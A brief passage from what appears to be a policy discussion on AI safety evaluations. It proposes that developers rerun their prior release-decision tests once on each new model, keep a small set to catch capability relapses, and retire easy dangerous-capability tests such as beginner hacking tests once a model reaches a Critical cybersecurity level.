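A sensible duty would therefore be narrow. A developer would rerun the tests behind its last release decision once on the next model, alongside any new tests, and could then retire the old ones that were no longer useful. It would keep a small set to detect relapses. Easy tests of dangerous abilities would usually be retired first, because once a model has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, passing a beginner's hacking test again can't change the safeguards it needs.
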